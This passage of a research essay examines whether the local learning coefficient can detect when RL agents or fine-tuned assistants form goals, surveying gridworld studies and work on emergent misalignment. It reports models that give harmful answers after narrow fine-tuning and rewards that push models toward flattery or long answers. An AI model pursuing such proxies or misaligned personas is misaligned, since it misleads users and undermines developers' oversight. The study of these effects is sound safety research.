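Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found a more abrupt change. Their agent forages in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid, and sees only a small window of it at a time. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it gets the most reward when it keeps its health, food, water and energy above half. Each episode takes place in a new arena.

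Early in training, the agent stayed near its starting point for long periods. After around 20,000 training iterations, several measures of its behaviour shifted abruptly. It travelled further, made better trade-offs between food and water, and made tools much more often. The reward curve reflected only part of this change, so someone tracking only the reward could have missed much of it.

It is unclear whether the agent acquired goals such as returning to a patch of food at this moment. Fully trained agents do return to patches they have found before, by direct routes, and prefer those where they saw more food and met fewer predators. But nobody tested whether the early agent would have gone to food that was easy to reach. It may have been pursuing the same things all along and only later learned to survive a long trip.

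The researchers also trained decoders to predict the agent's position from its memory state. The decoders did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future, and improved during training. In a later article also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning. They find it striking because the model has no training objective for planning.

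That description is accurate but omits that the agent had an extra objective, which rewarded it for reporting its current position. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed this objective, the decoders no longer did better than chance. The decoders' success with future positions may also come partly from information about the current position, because an agent can move only so far in 50 steps. The researchers did not edit the memory to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. The result shows that the agent's memory contains information about where it will be, but this is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban edits.

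### How these studies compare with LLC tracking

The table applies the four tests of a goal to each agent.

| Agent | Convergence | Prediction | Editing | Comparison | Measured during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | Passes | Mostly passes | Not tested | Not tested | At the end of each task |
| Maze network | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Not tested directly | No |
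| Sokoban | Passes | Not tested directly | Changes the route only | Comes closest | 50 early checkpoints |
| ForageWorld | Partly passes | Partly passes | Not tested | Not tested | At several points |

None of these papers reports an LLC for its agents, whereas the papers on the gridworld mouse report LLC curves but no edit of a target. So no case here lets researchers compare an LLC curve with a direct measure of a goal that has passed more than the behavioural tests.

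Researchers should be able to estimate the LLC for some of these agents. The theory requires, roughly, that actions have fixed effects, which is true of the mazes and Sokoban but probably not of ForageWorld, where animals move unpredictably. Researchers also wouldn't need to know the highest possible reward in a Sokoban level, because it cancels out when the estimate subtracts the regret at the checkpoint from the average regret nearby.

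Brown and Young's two-task agents are less suitable because the reward changes when the second task starts. Regret is measured against the reward, so the LLC would probably jump at that moment even if the network had not changed.

### An experiment that would join the two

A better experiment would keep the reward the same throughout and let the agent change its target on its own. Brown and Young found that crosses attract agents more than red does, which suggests a way to do this. Most training mazes would contain one object, a red cross. A small fraction would contain a blue cross and a red diamond in different places, and only the red diamond would give a reward. Agents would probably go for crosses first and turn to red objects later. A pilot study would have to confirm this and find a suitable fraction of two-object mazes.

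The researchers would save perhaps 40 checkpoints, spaced evenly in the logarithm of training time, and do the following at each one:

1. **Estimate the LLC** with more than one random seed, and mark the stage boundaries before anyone looks at the other measurements.
2. **Measure the preference** by placing a blue cross and a red diamond in new mazes, some with easy routes and some with a wall in the direct path. The agent's score for reaching each object matters, because a low score for the right object could just mean that the agent is clumsy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this kind of double scoring to show that their agents were still competent when they pursued the wrong goal.
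3. **Edit the target** by looking for internal values that track crosses or red objects, changing them to mark an empty cell, and counting how often the agent goes there. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control. The search has to start afresh at each checkpoint, since a network may change where it stores the information.

The third step is necessary because an agent's choices alone may not show what goal it is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, for example that the agent maximises a utility function and generalises perfectly to new environments.

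Researchers should record how often the agent chooses each option, not just which one it chooses more often. If the value of crosses slowly falls while the value of red slowly rises, the more frequent choice will change at a single checkpoint, making a gradual change look sudden.

A match between the LLC and the preference in a single run would mean little. Suppose the LLC curve has two boundaries, and a match means that one of them falls within one checkpoint of the change in preference. With 40 checkpoints, this would happen by chance in about 15% of runs. Matches in at least eight of ten runs would be much more convincing, since the probability of that by chance is less than one in 100,000.

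Even then, the LLC might reflect a general improvement in skill that happens at the same time. A second group of agents could train only in mazes with a single red cross. They would still learn to navigate but would have no reason to switch targets, so if the boundary also appeared in their curves, it would probably come from learning to navigate.

Researchers could train a third group of agents with red and blue swapped. Brown and Young point out that the two colours are interchangeable for their networks, because each occupies one channel of the image. On average, these agents should therefore have the same LLC curves as the main group, but prefer blue objects where the others prefer red. This would confirm that the curve can show at most when the target changes, and that researchers need the other measurements to identify the target.

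If the preference and the effect of the edits both changed at a boundary, and the control group had no such boundary, the LLC would have detected the formation of a goal. If they changed in the middle of a stage, the LLC would have missed it. The most useful result for safety would be a boundary that came before the change in behaviour, because it would give developers a warning.

The amount of computation seems manageable. Each LLC estimate for the gridworld mouse took about five GPU hours, so 40 checkpoints in each of ten runs would take about 2,000 GPU hours, and adding the two control groups would bring the total to about 6,000. Mazes with walls and longer episodes would take more, but researchers could start with a few widely spaced checkpoints and add others around any change they found.

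## Fine-tuned assistants as a test case

Mazes are convenient for testing whether the LLC can detect a goal, but developers care most about the goals of the language models behind AI assistants. Assistants act and learn from reward, and a bad tendency in one can affect many users. They might therefore be a better test than a simulated mouse, depending partly on what each step of their training changes.

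### How an assistant is made

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes three steps:

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, as the small language models did.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model still predicts tokens, but now in example dialogues, where only the tokens of the response count towards the loss. This teaches it to answer a prompt instead of just continuing it.
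3. **Alignment.** The model learns to give better responses, often through reinforcement learning. It writes responses, gets a score for each one, and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored well.

The score often comes from a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the one they prefer a higher score r. It converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer the first response, with the same formula that Brown and Young used for their maze agents' choices. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%.

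The model then learns to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A common way to write this is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response to prompt x, π is the model's current policy, π₀ is its policy before reinforcement learning, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies.

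Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the answer. The developers of the Mellum 2 language model used only such tasks for reinforcement learning. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), they wanted to avoid the noise that a learned reward would add.

### Where a goal-like stage could appear

Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, so the reasons for doubting that the small prediction models had goals apply here too. However, a much larger model may learn things that the small ones did not. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. It can change how the model tends to behave, but it does not reward the model for bringing about a result.

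Reinforcement learning is the training step most likely to produce a goal, because the model's own output now determines its reward. However, an episode may consist of a single response. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a contextual bandit problem, in which the policy responds to a prompt and the reward model scores the response. Nothing outside the model reacts until the response is finished, so there is little chance to see whether the model would work around obstacles to reach the same outcome. A longer task, such as fixing a program that keeps failing its tests, would provide more evidence.

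### Why assistants are an attractive test

Developers already deploy agents based on language models, particularly for coding, so a method that detected goals in them would be immediately useful. Some of these agents are likely to learn the wrong target, because the reward only approximates what developers want. Optimising too hard against a reward model can raise the score while the quality of the responses stagnates or falls, which *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) calls reward overoptimisation.

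Response length is a well-documented example. *Patterning in Practice* reports that people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data learn a much stronger preference for length. A model that pursued high scores could learn to write long answers instead of the good ones developers wanted.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between error and complexity could explain this. Preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data, and scarce data favor simple solutions. Suppose people choose the longer response 60% of the time. A reward model that uses only length can then reach a loss of about 0.673, against 0.693 for guessing. If a solution based on content has a loss of 0.5 and a λ that is higher by 1,000, a Bayesian learner prefers the length rule until it has about 64,000 comparisons. The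 dataset in *Patterning in Practice* has about 77,000. I chose these losses and complexities for illustration, and nobody has measured them, but they show that the argument could apply to datasets of realistic size.

### Why fine-tuning may leave little to find

Pretraining text contains the words of many kinds of people and fictional characters, so a pretrained model can already write like a careful adviser or a malicious one. Fine-tuning might only make one of these characters more likely, without building a goal.

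The penalty in the formula above pushes in this direction. The policy that maximises the formula is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / κ),

so it reweights responses that the model could already produce. Suppose the model flatters the user in 1% of its responses, flattery raises the score by 2, and κ is 0.5. Flattery then becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to everything else, and its share rises to about 36%. A behaviour with the same advantage that began at one in a billion would still be rarer than one in ten million. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but it too can only reward responses that the model actually writes.

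Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on the same maths problems with each method. Reinforcement learning brought minor gains in maths and a slight loss on tests of general knowledge, and both effects were larger with supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies existing capabilities. But they tested abilities, and dispositions might behave differently.

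A model's character could also change suddenly without any new structure forming. If a model initially gave a malicious character a probability of 0.1%, and that character was five times as likely as a helpful one to produce each training example, a Bayesian learner would give the malicious character a probability of 11% after three examples and 94% after six. The model already represented both characters before this training, so the LLC might hardly change while the behaviour changed completely.

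The amount of computation needed is another difficulty. Estimating regret normally requires new episodes for every sample, so here the altered network has to write responses one token at a time, and a reward model has to score them. Reusing old responses with the reweighting formula would help only a little. If the altered weights shift the log-probability of each token by about 0.1 in a random direction, 1,000 reweighted responses of 500 tokens each contain about as much information as 7 new ones. Elliott and colleagues say that scaling up will require substitutes for regret that take less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward.

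The theorem for agents assumes that each episode has a fixed reward, but the KL penalty depends on the policy itself. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to cover training with this penalty without some extension.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

The closest evidence of a goal-like stage in assistants comes from supervised fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models they trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching purposes, did not show the same effect.

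Other narrow datasets can also cause emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data respectively. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight responses to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others reported in 2025 that the change can be abrupt. They fine-tuned a model through a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Their smallest adapter had rank 1, so it changed a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, this takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. They found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and linked it to a sudden turn in the direction in which the adapter's weights were moving.

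Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this link. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the loop in the opposite order. To detect a turn, they compared the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps earlier and later:

cosine of the angle between (v_{t−5} − v_t) and (v_{t+5} − v_t).

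The value is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed direction.

The model became misaligned, and the measure spiked around step 200 of the first phase. But the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in the later phases. Rao and colleagues found no internal change that reliably predicted misalignment.

They also found that the data could create a misleading result. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. This weakens the case for a general transition, but it does not rule out an abrupt change in other settings, since they used one base model and mainly one dataset.

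### When the misbehaviour appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran a larger study on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 coding examples, saved about eight checkpoints along the way, and had it complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions for alignment. They counted a model trained on insecure code as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code.

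Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and each of these models had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned with one seed. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint where its alignment was still normal. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, alignment stayed close to that of the secure-code model until step 8 and then fell sharply.

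This delay is promising for LLC tracking because, if the model learns the task first and becomes misaligned later, learning the task would not easily explain a boundary at the later point. But with about eight checkpoints, a change that looks sharp could have taken five steps, or 640 examples. A checkpoint counts as normal if it shows no statistically significant difference, so a small drift could also have started before the last normal one.

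Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a smoother pattern. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. They also tried several learning rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

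The way researchers count misaligned answers may explain some of the disagreement. Rao and colleagues called an answer misaligned if it was coherent and its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average falls steadily during training:

| Average alignment score | Share of answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% |
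| 70 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 9% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |

The average falls by 20 each time, but the right-hand column alone shows almost no change and then a rapid one. A continuous measure avoids this problem. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also uses a continuous measure, the amount by which fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one.

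### What the LLC might add

None of these studies seems to have measured the LLC. Starting with emergent misalignment would take relatively little compute, because supervised fine-tuning uses an ordinary loss and researchers can estimate the LLC without generating responses. The refined LLC also suits adapters well, since researchers can restrict the measurement to the adapter.

The free energy formula could then help explain why the misbehaviour is broad. *Follow the Gradient* reports later work which found that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and has a lower loss than a narrow one. If the broad solution also has a lower λ, a Bayesian learner would prefer it with any amount of data, and the model would not go through a separate stage of misbehaving only in its training subject. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that there is such a stage, since the coding task came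 first. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that models started to write vulnerable code slightly before they misbehaved more broadly. Measuring λ for both solutions would show whether the formula predicts the right order.

A boundary in the LLC curve could still have little to do with alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, who found that alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. The LLC might mostly reflect the other 97%. A control run on secure code would help, but it would also differ in style, so researchers would need to measure style and alignment separately at each checkpoint.

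Even a clear boundary would show only a change in disposition, which is less than a goal. The misaligned models give harmful answers on many subjects, so "behaves like a malicious character" predicts their answers better than "writes insecure code" does. Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Rao and colleagues describe earlier work that found features for misaligned personas and could use them to control the misbehaviour. But completing a sentence about revenge does not show that a model would work around obstacles to reach an outcome, or that it compares outcomes before it answers.

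The starting model also accounts for part of the result. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment across questions from the network's internal response to each question before the narrow fine-tuning. We would expect this if fine-tuning partly brings out tendencies that were already there.

### Susceptibilities for preference training

In May 2026, Elliott and colleagues proposed applying susceptibilities to training from human preferences. Researchers would make a prompt more common, much as they made one starting position of the mouse more likely, or change the reward for responses to it. They would then measure how parts of the assistant respond. They could also study the reward model to see which features of the preference data it handles together.

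The reward model is the easier of the two, because it learns from fixed comparisons and doesn't generate responses. In *Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, George Wang and colleagues reweighted a reward model's training comparisons to reduce its bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. The model was built from Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over five runs, on a benchmark that separates quality from style.

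| Test comparison | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The reweighting made the model rely less on style and hardly changed its overall accuracy. But accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on comparisons where the better answer was a full reply to a harmless request and the worse one was a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these comparisons, and restoring their normal weight reversed about two thirds of the drop.

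The weights computed for this model also worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, where accuracy on the hardest comparisons rose by 16.0 and 13.6 percentage points. On Llama 3.1, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points. So the method can find influential training data in a network of realistic size, using about 2,000 GPU hours. But Wang and colleagues measured only one trained checkpoint, so the result doesn't show when the bias formed, or whether an assistant trained on the reward model's scores would come to pursue length.

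### Following preferences through training

A different research agenda is to track an assistant's goals and beliefs through training without looking inside the network. It builds on the maze experiments of Brown and Young, who described each agent's preferences with a few scores and predicted those scores from its training history. Researchers would give the assistant choices between values, such as honesty and kindness, and see how training on one trait changes the others.

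The agenda assumes that an assistant's behaviour in new situations has a structure, that a few interpretable quantities can capture that structure, that the training history predicts how those quantities change, and that the predictions carry over to new kinds of training. There is some evidence from language models for the first two, but nobody has directly tested the last two on them. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* has a similar aim and uses models from cognitive science to study how values develop during reinforcement learning.

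This approach would complement the LLC, because the scores measure what the assistant prefers and the LLC curve shows when its solution changes. But choices between values are still behaviour, and an assistant that says it prefers honesty may be describing the answer its training rewarded. Researchers would therefore also need tests in which the assistant has to give something up to be honest.

### Assistants and small agents compared

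| | Small agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Chosen by the researchers | Unknown |
| Start of training | Random weights | A model that can already imitate many characters |
| Regret | Exact in the gridworld | Estimated from generated responses |
| Repeated runs | Often 100 or more | Usually a few |
| Relevance to deployed systems | Indirect | Direct |

The first row matters most because, in the gridworld, researchers knew that the corner and the cheese were the main candidates and could check every position. With an assistant, they could find a boundary in the LLC curve and have no way to tell whether a goal had formed there. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism against which to check such measurements. If researchers found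 no boundary, they would not know whether the method had failed or there was no goal to find.

It therefore makes sense to start with small agents, which are the better test of whether the method works, even though assistants are the better test of whether it is useful. But success with small agents might not carry over to assistants, because training from random weights has to build a target, while fine-tuning may only have to select one that already exists.

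A small pretrained language model could help bridge this gap. Timaeus, the organisation where Elliott and colleagues work, has uploaded models whose names suggest work of this kind, including a one-billion-parameter version of Pythia whose name refers to reinforcement learning and sentiment. These names are not evidence of how the models were trained or what anyone found in them, and no paper about the models seems to have appeared.

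One possible experiment is a text version of the maze, in which the model reads a description, writes one word for each move, and is rewarded for reaching the right object. The researchers would know the candidate targets, a program could check the result, and each episode would need only a few dozen words. They could train some models from random weights and others from pretrained ones. If both groups changed targets during training but only the models trained from random weights showed a boundary in the LLC, that would suggest that the method detects when a model builds a new target but misses when it selects one it already had.
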